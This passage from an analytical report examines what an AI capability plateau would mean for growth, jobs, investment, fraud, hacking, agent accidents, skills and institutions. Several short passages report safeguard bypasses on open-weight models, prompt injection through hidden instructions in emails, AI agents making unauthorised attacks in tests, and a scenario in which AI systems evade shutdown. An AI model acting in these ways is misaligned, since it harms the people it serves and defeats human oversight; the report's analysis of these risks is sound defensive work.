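Karger and colleagues divided the variation in the economists' forecasts of growth to 2030 into its sources, to measure how much of their disagreement was about economics and how much was about AI capability. Disagreement about which scenario would happen accounted for 0.3% of the variation, and disagreement about growth within the same scenario accounted for 16%. Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario accounted for 79%. Some of the apparent disagreement about economics may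 be about capability, because two people could imagine different AI systems when they read the same scenario description.

For the same reason, knowing that AI will plateau would make growth only slightly easier to predict. When Karger and colleagues ruled out the rapid scenario, the spread of the economists' growth forecasts narrowed by only 9%.

### Has AI already cost young people jobs?

Output and employment can move in opposite directions. Tawil gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four self-service tills and one person to supervise them. Productivity rises, but the shop cuts three jobs unless customers buy much more. More shops can install these tills even if the tills don't improve.

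The best-known evidence that AI is reducing employment among young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. It found that after generative AI became widespread, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other workers. According to Tawil, a November 2025 update put the fall at 16%. Older workers in the same occupations were largely unaffected. Wages in exposed jobs rose, which would make sense if firms were keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners.

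The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard tested this explanation in Denmark and found a similar fall among young workers, but it had no clear link to whether their employers had adopted generative AI. If AI caused the fall, the firms that used AI should have had a larger one. Other plausible causes are the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, and cutbacks by technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic.

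But the Danish result doesn't entirely rule out that AI has reduced employment. A design agency that never uses AI can lose work because its clients start making their own posters with it. Firms might also stop hiring because they expect AI to do the work soon. A comparison between employers that do and don't use AI would miss both effects.

More recent evidence points to a small effect so far. Karger and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Davis, which found that employment in the most exposed sectors had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022 but that wages had not fallen. Carollo and colleagues see some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, and expect most of the transition to come later. Arnon estimates that AI could do every task in only about 1% of American jobs. Employment in those jobs was 0.75% lower in 2024 than in 2021.

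A plateau might reduce jobs without causing many layoffs. In Korinek and colleagues' "substantial" scenario, employment in *cognitive occupations* (management, professional, sales and office jobs) falls by 3.9% between mid-2026 and 2030, or about 1.1% a year. Normally, about 7% of these workers leave their jobs and become unemployed each year, so employers could make the whole reduction by leaving about one in seven of those vacancies unfilled. The losses would then fall on job applicants, many of them young, so forecasters should expect to see early-career hiring fall first.

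How much unemployment rises depends on how quickly people can change occupations. Of the unemployed sales and office workers who find a new job, 28% move out of cognitive work, compared with 10% of managers and professionals. Without AI, the unemployment rate would be 3.8% in 2030. It reaches 3.9% in the modest scenario, where cognitive employment falls by 0.5%, and 4.6% in the substantial scenario.

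Cognitive workers and other workers could diverge more in pay than in employment. In the substantial scenario, the average cognitive wage is 0.3% lower than it would have been without AI, while other wages are 5.9% higher, because AI makes cognitive work cheaper and leaves other work comparatively scarce. Labour's share of national income falls from 60% to 56%. The model treats all cognitive workers alike, so it can't estimate how much worse an illustrator might do than a manager.

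### Could existing methods automate most office work?

These forecasts assume that a plateau would limit what AI can do in each job. But in May 2025, Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that existing training methods could automate most office work within about five years, even if researchers found no better algorithms, as long as companies collected enough of the right data. A company would record how people do a task, build a way to score attempts at it, and use reinforcement learning to train a model until it did the task well.

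The economic case for spending on training data for specific tasks is strong. The US economy produces about $30 trillion a year, and 60% of that goes to workers. About 62% of workers have cognitive jobs, so if they earned the average wage, they would earn roughly $11 trillion in total. Suppose this work consisted of 10,000 kinds of task of equal value. Each would cost employers about $1.1 billion a year, so spending $10 million on training data for one of them would pay off within a year if it let AI do 1% of that work for almost nothing.

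Patel doubted it, guessing in an essay the following month that less than 25% of white-collar jobs would disappear if AI progress stopped completely. He argued that large companies weren't being slow or stubborn, since people are useful at work mainly because they learn from feedback, build up context and correct their own mistakes. A new editor will make poor choices in the first week and good ones after six months, but a model starts each session with the same abilities. A user can write longer instructions, but Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by having each student try once, then writing notes for the next student.

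Forecasters disagree about whether training a model on a task in advance can replace learning on the job. It probably can for tasks that are much the same everywhere, such as checking invoices against orders. It is less likely to work for an office manager's job, which depends on knowing which supplier always delivers late and which director hates surprises, because that knowledge differs from firm to firm and changes constantly.

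They also differ on whether companies can get the data, because advice whose value becomes clear only years later is much harder to score than a spreadsheet that has to balance.

Evidence since then supports both sides. Models have improved greatly at work that software can check, and GDPval suggests they can match professionals on many well-specified assignments. But as of late 2026, Patel still considers their inability to learn on the job the main obstacle. Because models kept improving throughout, none of this evidence tests what existing methods could achieve on their own.

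Douglas and Bricken's proposal would also make a plateau harder to define. A model trained on ten thousand office tasks could do things that no earlier model could, so the best models would improve even without new algorithms. Part of their argument is therefore that a shortage of ideas wouldn't cause a plateau while companies could still buy data. This argument wouldn't apply if a law banned further training.

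Even Patel, a sceptic, thought that models from 2025 might eventually replace up to 25% of white-collar workers. A loss of 25% would be larger than the 21.5% fall in cognitive employment in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. But Patel set no deadline, and a loss spread over twenty years would do much less damage than one by 2030.

### What would happen to AI investment?

Companies are spending on the assumption that AI will keep improving, or at least that demand for it will keep growing quickly. The Next Web reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending by late October (*Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, 2026). The total includes energy contracts and leases of up to 30 years, so the companies couldn't cancel all of it quickly.

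If models stopped improving, AI companies would still need more computing power to serve customers as use spread. But most of their computing goes to research and training, and they would have much less reason to pay for larger training runs if these no longer produced better models. Investment would probably hold up better if the companies kept improving models but withheld them, because they would still need the chips.

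A sharp cut in investment would first lower output. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that the same five companies invested about $448 billion in 2025, or roughly 1.5% of US GDP. Halving that would remove spending worth about 0.75% of GDP. Other countries would bear some of the loss because they make many of the chips, but the rest could outweigh more than a year of the productivity gains possible under a plateau. Builders and electricians, whose wages rise in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, would be among the first to lose work.

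The published forecasts leave out financial disruption. Anthropic says its model excludes both this and the demand created by building data centres. Some respondents to the survey by Karger and colleagues did consider financial disruption, and people who work on AI policy mentioned an investment bubble more often than any other group. One of them warned that if AI fell short of expectations, companies would find it much harder to raise money.

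A crash would also make some things cheaper. According to Carollo and colleagues, the building boom has raised the prices of goods that data centres need, such as memory chips, enough to push up overall US inflation. Those prices would fall. The owners of finished data centres would also compete for customers, because once they have paid for the chips, renting them out for anything above running costs is better than leaving them idle. After the dot-com crash, cheap surplus fibre helped internet use keep growing. Surplus AI chips would be useful for less time, since they wear out and become outdated sooner than buried cable.

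Cheaper computing would mainly help with tasks that take a model hours. Most other uses depend on what firms spend on training staff, connecting models to their records and checking the results, and a recession would leave them less money for that. Some AI suppliers might also fail. Their customers could move to open-weight models, but Carollo and colleagues cite data from spring 2026 showing that fewer than 6% of consumers who use AI chose such models, and the figure for businesses was similar.

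Investors who stay cautious for years might do the most lasting damage. Korinek and colleagues reran their scenarios with scarcer capital. In the substantial scenario, this cut the GDP gain by 2030 from 8.3% to 6.4% and left the average wage 1.6% below its path without AI, instead of 2.1% above it. Scarce capital earns a higher return, so more of the gain goes to its owners.

A crash would probably have little effect on the adoption rate, since most people use AI for tasks that cost almost nothing. It would be more likely to delay deep use, which depends on firms spending money to reorganise. If enough suppliers survived to keep the existing models running, the delay might last only as long as the recession.

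## Which harms from misuse and accidents would keep growing?

During a plateau, fraud and fake sexual images would probably keep growing the longest, because models are already good enough for both and no software update can protect the victims. A recession might delay firms that want to reorganise around AI, but it wouldn't hold back criminals much, because many of them need only a model and some targets. Hacking would probably get worse for a while and could then ease as defenders fixed the flaws that existing models can find. Accidents would increase with the number of AI agents, unless firms learned to prevent them faster than they added agents.

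### How a dangerous ability spreads

New abilities usually appear first in closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, watch for misuse and ban users. Some months later, another company releases an open-weight model with similar abilities. Its developer can't monitor the people who download it, improve the safeguards on their copies or take the copies back, and those people can often undo the refusal training. The ability therefore reaches people the first developer would have turned away, and more of them can afford it as prices fall.

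A plateau wouldn't stop AI abilities from spreading to cheaper hardware. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner points out that the cost of reproducing any given ability falls over time, even as the cost of training the best model rises. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the best models from a year earlier or less.

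The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking by finding which earlier closed models they can match. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks and one from almost seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. Through most of 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

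At the time, AISI didn't know whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. Open-weight models have since done so. In AISI's latest measurement, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI performs about as well as a closed model from June. Moonshot published the weights in November, a lag of about five months. Other estimates are similar. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind, and Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability since January 2026.

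If the best models stopped improving in December 2026, open-weight models would probably match them at hacking by the middle of 2027. A total freeze would prevent this, because nobody would release new open-weight models either. A legal halt would prevent it only if the law also covered the companies catching up.

Safeguards on recent open-weight models are weak even before anyone tampers with them. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on Claude models with safeguards. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Zhipu, but government testers have found similar weaknesses. AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again a few times, and the US government's CAISI found that GLM-5.2's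 safeguards allow it to help develop attacks.

Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. At list prices, a long simulated attack cost AISI's testers about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

### Fraud and impersonation

Americans reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, 26% more than in 2024, according to PPC Land's summary of the FBI's annual figures. For the first time, the FBI counted complaints that mentioned AI, recording 22,364 with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of the total. Even if all of those losses were new in 2025, they would account for only about a fifth of the year's increase.

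iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that complaints linked AI to $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams. These scams often involve weeks of friendly messages, which a chatbot can write as easily as a person can. The FBI says its AI figures may be too low. A victim who hears a cloned voice, for example, may never find out that it was fake.

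The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. But 71% of the AI-related losses came from investment scams, where victims tend to lose a lot anyway, so the difference doesn't show that AI makes fraud more lucrative.

Deltaplex News' *FBI Reports Record $21 Billion Lost to Cybercrime in 2025* lists cloned voices, fake social media profiles, forged identity documents and realistic videos among the methods that fraudsters now use. All of these work with existing models. As more fraudsters adopt them, they can afford to approach more people. It is worth a fraudster's time to work on a target when

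p × L > c,

where p is the chance that the target pays, L is the amount they would lose and c is the cost of trying to persuade them. Suppose L is $5,000 and persuasion takes ten hours of messages from a worker who earns $5 an hour, so c is $50. The fraudster will bother only with people who have at least a 1% chance of paying. If a chatbot cuts the cost to 50 cents, anyone with a 0.01% chance is worth approaching. Someone with a 0.1% chance used to cost the fraudster $45 more than they brought in on average, and now brings in a profit of $4.50.

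Many defences, such as a bank's phone call before a large transfer, work equally well whether or not the fraudster uses AI, because they interrupt the payment. Since 2024, the FBI's Operation Level Up has looked for victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud and warned them, sometimes before they realise they are being defrauded.

But cheap persuasion makes fraud harder to deter. If banks stopped 40% of the payments in the example, the fraudster would still take an average of $3 from each target, at a cost of 50 cents per approach. Banks would have to stop more than 90% of the payments to make the fraud unprofitable. Partial defences would still spare many victims, but fraudsters would have little reason to give up. Attempts would therefore probably keep rising during a plateau.

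### Fake sexual images

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it. It identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). In October it announced that it had found more AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to a headline in its *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*.

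These figures count what the charity's analysts found, so they also depend on how and where the analysts looked. But reports from children have risen too. Under-18s in the UK can report sexual images of themselves through a service called Report Remove. The CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* says the service received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 about images that children believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate roughly doubled. Some of the fakes may have been made with ordinary image editing rather than AI.

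Image generators improved over this period, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from wider use. But the harm comes from images that other people find believable, which existing generators can produce. Other kinds of AI make the images easier to distribute. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* warns that AI coding tools and agents may let offenders with little technical knowledge build and maintain websites and apps, and rebuild them when someone takes them down.

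The charity wants governments to require AI products to be safe by design, ban apps that generate nude images of real people, and treat AI-generated abuse material in law like any other abuse material. In a poll published alongside its 2026 figures, 82% of British adults said the government must make sure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design. Such laws could keep the apps from most teenagers, because app stores and web hosts have to obey them. They would do much less to stop offenders who have already downloaded an open-weight model. Removing an image quickly limits how many people see it but can't undo the harm to the child.

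### Hacking

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the strongest public models, with their safeguards off, can now break into a well-secured simulated company network without human help. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

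Reported losses from hacking are small compared with those from fraud. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* puts online fraud losses at more than $17.7 billion, which leaves at most about $3.2 billion for everything else Americans reported to the FBI, including hacking. Reported losses probably understate the damage from hacking, because companies often have reasons to keep quiet about a break-in and the cost of a closed hospital ward is hard to calculate.

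Cheaper models would make more attacks affordable for ordinary criminals. Software makers sometimes publish the code that fixes a flaw before users get the update, so an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw in the old version. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had done this for six Firefox releases. It produced attacks that worked after a single click and cost roughly $1,000 each. If the cost of a fixed AI task fell fourfold a year, the conservative rate that Genewein and colleagues use, the same attack would cost about $16 after three years. At Zhu's slower rate of 40% a year, it would cost about $216.

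But software flaws, unlike people's willingness to trust a stranger, can be fixed permanently. Suppose existing models can find 1,000 flaws in software that a bank and a hospital both use. If the bank fixes 20% of its remaining flaws each month, it will have about 70 left after a year. If the hospital fixes 5% a month, it will still have about 540. When a better model can find another 1,000 flaws, both will have 1,000 more to fix. During a plateau, models would find far fewer new flaws, so even the hospital would eventually catch up.

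This example is too optimistic in two ways. Programmers keep writing new code, which contains new flaws. And as computing gets cheaper, attackers can search for longer with the same model and find flaws that a short search would miss. Defenders can also search for longer, and they can check new code before anyone uses it.

Some evidence suggests that hardening works. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the AI security company Irregular found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws across a range of targets, but its attacks failed against fully hardened ones. Most organisations probably aren't fully hardened, so the harm from hacking depends largely on how quickly the weaker ones improve their defences.

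Open-weight models can help with that too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the network equipment maker Cisco released open-weight models that look for flaws in code, and that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, who opposes openly releasing dangerous abilities, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that fast. This difference in speed would matter less if the best models stopped improving, because the gang's new tactics would still be limited to what existing models could do.

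### Accidents with AI agents

Accidents don't require anyone to have bad intentions. A rough formula for the damage that a firm's agents do by mistake in a year is

damage = agents × actions per agent × chance that an action goes badly wrong × cost of each mistake.

Suppose a firm has ten AI agents that each take 50,000 actions a year, and one action in 100,000 goes badly wrong. The firm can expect five bad mistakes a year. If the agents only draft invoices and each mistake wastes $50 of staff time, the mistakes cost $250. If the firm later has 200 agents and lets them pay invoices, it can expect 100 mistakes a year. At $5,000 each, they would cost $500,000, or 2,000 times as much, even though the model hasn't changed.

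Wider use would increase accidents as firms added agents and gave each one more access. These two factors also affect each other, because agents that pass work to one another can pass on mistakes.

Newer models aren't necessarily safer. In September 2026, AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. AISI has also published an incident report about an agent's unauthorised behaviour during one of AISI's own routine hacking tests. If the best models stopped becoming more capable, developers could still train them to behave better, and in a frontier-only plateau they would have more time to do so.

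Aviation became far safer even as traffic grew, partly because investigators learned from each crash. Firms that used the same model for several years could likewise learn from its mistakes by pooling their records, but they would need to report accidents, as airlines do. McKinsey found that often no one in an organisation can say who is accountable for an AI system, which suggests that many firms would not report them.

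Firms that use the same model also share its weaknesses. An attacker can hide instructions in an email or a web page, and an agent that reads them may follow them instead of its owner's orders. A trick that works on one firm's agent may work on thousands of others. A plateau would also give attackers time to study the same model. Someone running an old copy of an open-weight model might never install the developer's improved version.

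### Buying time

Adaptation can limit all these harms, but it takes time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) recommends it as a complement to controls on which AI systems companies build and who can use them, because such controls get harder as more companies develop advanced AI, and they block good uses along with bad ones.

Toner similarly argues that keeping a fixed AI ability from criminals would require intrusive monitoring that would work less well each year. Toner compares this to nuclear weapons, whose spread governments limit partly by controlling enriched uranium. If the amount needed for a bomb kept shrinking, inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that controlling nuclear weapons has required an international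 inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, despite the advantage of a physical bottleneck.

Toner calls the period before an ability becomes widely available an *adaptation buffer* and proposes using it to prepare. Governments could teach operators of power grids and other critical services what attacks to expect. Security companies could build the newest models into their products before attackers get equivalent ones. Public bodies could plan how to recover from a large attack. Companies could lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, and researchers could do so by predicting dangerous abilities earlier.

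Anthropic gave defenders a head start in April 2026 by restricting Claude Mythos Preview to trusted organisations. Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. About five months later, attackers could get similar abilities from GLM-5.3. The head start was useful, but finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone writes a fix and users install it.

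Defenders have a buffer between the time the best models gain a new ability and the time attackers get it. While models keep improving, these buffers overlap, so a hospital still responding to the abilities of April's models has to start preparing for June's. In a plateau, the last buffer would close within perhaps half a year, and no new one would open. Defenders would then have years to catch up, but for most of that time attackers would have models as good as theirs, so a plateau wouldn't prevent a difficult period soon after it began.

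Toner thinks the strategy could fail if the buffer is too short or critical services are too hard to upgrade. She also warns that new techniques could suddenly make already widespread models much better at hacking. This could still happen in a frontier-only plateau, because programmers would keep improving the software around the models. Toner is most pessimistic about a world where AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive at once, but a plateau would remove much of that danger. She doubts that adaptation would work against AI systems that are smarter than people and escape human control.

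Defenders would also need money, which an AI crash could make scarcer. GO-Science assumes that investment cuts hold back safety research in both of its slow-progress scenarios.

### Two British scenarios for 2030

Comparing GO-Science's Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios shows how much harm can vary when capability stays the same. The table gives all six of their scores, each out of 5. On the security scale, a higher score means fewer and milder accidents and attacks. On the model access scale, it means AI is cheaper, more companies can build leading models, and open-weight models come closer to closed ones.

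| | Slow Burn | Open Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 |
| Distribution and model access | 3 | 5 |
| Security | 4 | 2 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 |
| Labour displacement | 1 | 3 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 |

The scenarios diverge mainly because of who has good models and what people let them do. In Open Frontier, a conflict disrupts chip supplies and pushes businesses towards open-weight models, which need less computing power and are easy to adapt. Firms therefore give AI more access and replace more workers. Criminals and hostile states remove the models' safeguards and run hacking campaigns that last for weeks. Operators sometimes lose control of AI systems, some of which evade shutdown and cause service outages.

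In the Slow Burn scenario, open-weight models also catch up, but less completely. Firms give agents so little freedom that a typical accident is a deleted email or document. Defences keep pace partly because AI helps programmers find flaws and write software with far fewer bugs. Synthetic media still damages trust in news and elections.

GO-Science doesn't say how likely either scenario is. The scenarios can't show how much of the difference in security comes from open-weight models, because Open Frontier also has more international conflict, which gives states more reason to attack one another, and more adoption, which gives attackers more to hijack. The experts left out any new action by the British government to keep the scenarios useful for testing policy, but such action could change the security score.

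In both scenarios, progress continues until 2028 and then slows, though models may keep improving slowly afterwards. Defenders therefore face about two more years of new abilities than they would if models stopped improving in December 2026. A plateau now would spare defenders those later improvements, but many systems would still be unprepared for the models of 2026 when it began.

The evidence so far fits parts of both scenarios. Firms have been slow to give AI deep access to their work, and fully hardened systems seem to withstand attack, as in Slow Burn. But attackers can already download models only a few months behind the best, as in Open Frontier. Spring 2026 data cited by Carollo and colleagues suggest that few legitimate businesses choose open-weight models, but attackers can use them regardless. A plateau could therefore combine Slow Burn's small economic gains with Open Frontier's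 poor security, at least until defenders caught up.

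## What would years of reliance on AI do to skills, institutions and power?

Some harms from AI could build up slowly through ordinary use, rather than through separate incidents such as fraud or accidents. People who hand work to AI for years may lose skills, or never learn them. Institutions may lose ways of judging people that depend on good work being hard to produce. Organisations that all rely on the same few models could fail at the same time. Most of the evidence covers only minutes, weeks or months of use, so any forecast for ten years is an extrapolation.

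### Do people get worse at working without AI?

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The AI group averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The AI group wasn't significantly faster at the tasks. The score gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check AI's work.

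Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In one, people practised fractions with or without GPT-5, then tried three more problems without it. Those who had practised with GPT-5 solved 71% of these, and the others solved 77%. An earlier version found a wider gap, 57% against 74%, but it had probably excluded more weak participants from the group without AI. People who had used AI also skipped more problems, though in the later version that difference could have been due to chance. These effects appeared after about 15 minutes.

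Contractor and Reyes (2026) found the opposite in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test they took without AI straight afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later.

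Incentives probably explain part of the difference. Shen and Tamkin told the programmers to finish as fast as possible, and Liu and colleagues paid people the same whether or not their answers were right. Contractor and Reyes tied students' pay to their performance, so the students had a reason to learn. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% of people with AI mostly asked it for answers, and they did worse afterwards than those who asked for hints. In Contractor and Reyes's study, only 9% of the students who used AI mainly had it do the work for them, and their essays were no better than other students' a week later. People in both studies chose how to use AI, so weaker or less motivated people may have been more likely to ask for answers. Most jobs reward finishing the task, as Shen and Tamkin's experiment did, so skill loss seems more likely at work than in a course with a supervised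 exam.

Product design also affects how much AI use harms learning. Knowledge at Wharton describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey. One group practised mathematics with a chatbot based on GPT-4, another used a version that gave hints instead of answers, and a third had only textbooks and notes. After the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the ordinary chatbot got grades 17% lower than those who had never had AI. Students who had used the hint version, which ran on the same model, avoided most of that loss. Developers could therefore reduce the harm during a plateau without improving their models, if customers were willing to use a product that sometimes withholds the answer.

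Falling prices, however, could weaken skills by leading people to rely on AI more. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles and a simulated assistant, people asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once help was no longer available.

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review from Stanford's AI Hub for Education, finds mixed results. Walker, Fesler and colleagues judged that only 52 of the 1,686 papers in the hub's collection gave strong evidence of cause and effect. Students tended to learn more when AI explained material than when it produced their work, but neither use helped consistently. One study of everyday use found that after ChatGPT came out, students on an American mathematics platform spent less time on practice problems they could paste into a chatbot than on problems with graphs,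 which were harder to paste. They then did worse in supervised tests on the kind they had been able to paste.

The review found no evidence on whether any learning gains last longer than about a week. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports that an audit of meta-analyses on AI in education found serious flaws in the ones it examined, all of which had reached positive conclusions.

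There is less evidence about people who are already skilled. Some hospitals use AI to highlight possible growths on screen while a doctor examines a patient's bowel with a camera. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. In examinations without AI, they found adenomas (growths that can become cancer) in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced the AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods, so the patients may have differed.

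A newer trial in Norway found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. The experienced doctors found growths of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after. The trial was too small to rule out a decline, because its margin of error includes a fall to about 23%. Doctors in training found more growths while they had the AI, but not significantly more once it was gone, so the trial found neither lasting learning nor loss of skill among them.

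### Where would the next experts come from?

Even if AI leaves existing experts' skills intact, firms that hire fewer beginners will have fewer experts later. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that junior jobs are where future managers and technical leaders learn their trade. Cash machines and office software also replaced some tasks, but they usually left people other ways into the occupation, whereas AI is often aimed at the work that beginners learn from.

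The shortage would take years to appear. Suppose a profession takes on 100 beginners a year, who need ten years to become experts and then work for another 30, so it has 3,000 experts. If employers cut their intake to 70 a year, the number of experts doesn't change for a decade, because everyone who becomes an expert in that time has already started. After that, 100 retire each year and only 70 replace them, leaving 2,700 experts after 20 years and 2,100 after 40. If employers noticed the problem in year 15 and went back to hiring 100 beginners a year, the number of experts would still fall until year 25, to 2,550.

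A plateau would make such a shortage more harmful. If models kept improving, they might be able to do the experts' work by the time the experts retired. If models stopped at the level of December 2026, firms would still need people to check AI's output, and would have trained too few of them. Economists still disagree about whether AI has caused any of the recent fall in young people's employment, so it isn't clear whether this process has begun.

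Experts could also become less skilled without any fall in the number of junior jobs. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which beginners pick up practical know-how by working beside an expert. Beginners have no savings and can't borrow against the know-how they will gain, so all they can offer in return for training is their labour, which is worth less once machines do routine work. The best experts therefore take on fewer beginners, and the rest learn from worse experts. Output rises at first, but good practice spreads more slowly, so growth can fall.

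In Ide's model, AI can also have the opposite effect if it saves experts enough time on supervision, because the best ones can then take on more beginners. Ide thinks early evidence fits the pessimistic case better but says there is little direct evidence on which beginners now work for whom.

Employers could replace the lost practice with deliberate training, as airlines do when they make pilots rehearse emergencies in simulators. But a firm that pays for years of training can lose the worker to a rival, so many firms would prefer that someone else paid. Beginners may not learn the skills just by using AI, either. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 study in which patent lawyers used an AI drafting assistant. When they later worked without it, the senior lawyers did better work, but the junior ones did not.

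### When effort stops being a filter

Many institutions have relied on work being hard to produce to limit how much of it they must judge. Writing a research paper used to take months, so few people sent conferences papers they didn't understand.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers in each of 2025 and 2026. The public list for 2027 has 1,665, according to STOC. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes how AI now lets people solve important open problems without understanding them or why anyone cares about them. If each paper needed three reviews, the committee's 99 members would each have to write, or find someone else to write, about 50 instead of 24.

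More submissions also lead to more mistakes, even if reviewers are as careful as before. Suppose 200 papers deserve a place each year and reviewers wrongly accept 5% of the rest. They would accept 30 weak papers if 800 were submitted, and about 73 if 1,665 were. Some of the extra papers will be good, because AI can now prove important results. But those papers still take time to judge, and a speaker who can't answer questions about a correct proof is little use to the audience.

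STOC's organisers responded with rules that make submitting a paper take effort again, in ways that AI can't easily reduce. An author can appear on at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Each paper needs a 20 to 30 minute video of an author explaining it, and reviewers may reject a paper purely because the talk is poor, according to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*. Authors and reviewers may both use AI if they disclose it. Even with the new rules, the number of submissions was slightly above the 1,200 to 1,600 the organisers had expected. The rules also burden honest authors, who must spend time on a video and can no longer rely on anonymity to protect them from reviewers' prejudice against unknown names.

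Submissions have grown even faster at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. STOC's organisers put them at 12,000 for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027. Interest in the subject explains some of that growth. Other conferences have also changed their rules. FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability in computing, prohibited AI-generated text in 2026 but allows it for 2027 if authors disclose it and take full responsibility (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*). Disclosure depends on authors being honest and does not reduce the number of papers.

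Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that peer review, hiring and promotion in universities all assume that a result takes a long time to produce and that its author has checked it. They point out that institutions change over years while models improve over months, so a policy designed for today's models takes effect after better ones have replaced them. A plateau would remove that problem. A conference could try a rule, see how authors got around it and write a better one for the same models. It would still have to handle a growing number of submissions, since more people would learn to use the models and the cost of using them would keep falling.

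### When many organisations depend on the same models

Using the best available model can be sensible for each organisation and still leave everyone worse off. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject a good applicant 20% of the time. If they judge independently, a good applicant has about a 1 in 3,000 chance (0.2⁵) of being rejected by all five. If they all use the same model and it gives the same verdict each time, that chance rises to 1 in 5, even though the average employer makes as many mistakes as before. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that firms sharing an algorithm can make worse hires overall even when the algorithm is more accurate than any of their own recruiters.

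The same arithmetic applies to breakdowns. If 100 hospitals use different systems that each fail one day in 100, about one hospital has trouble on a typical day, and its neighbours can take its patients. If they all use one system that fails equally often, all 100 fail together about one day in 100 and can't take each other's patients.

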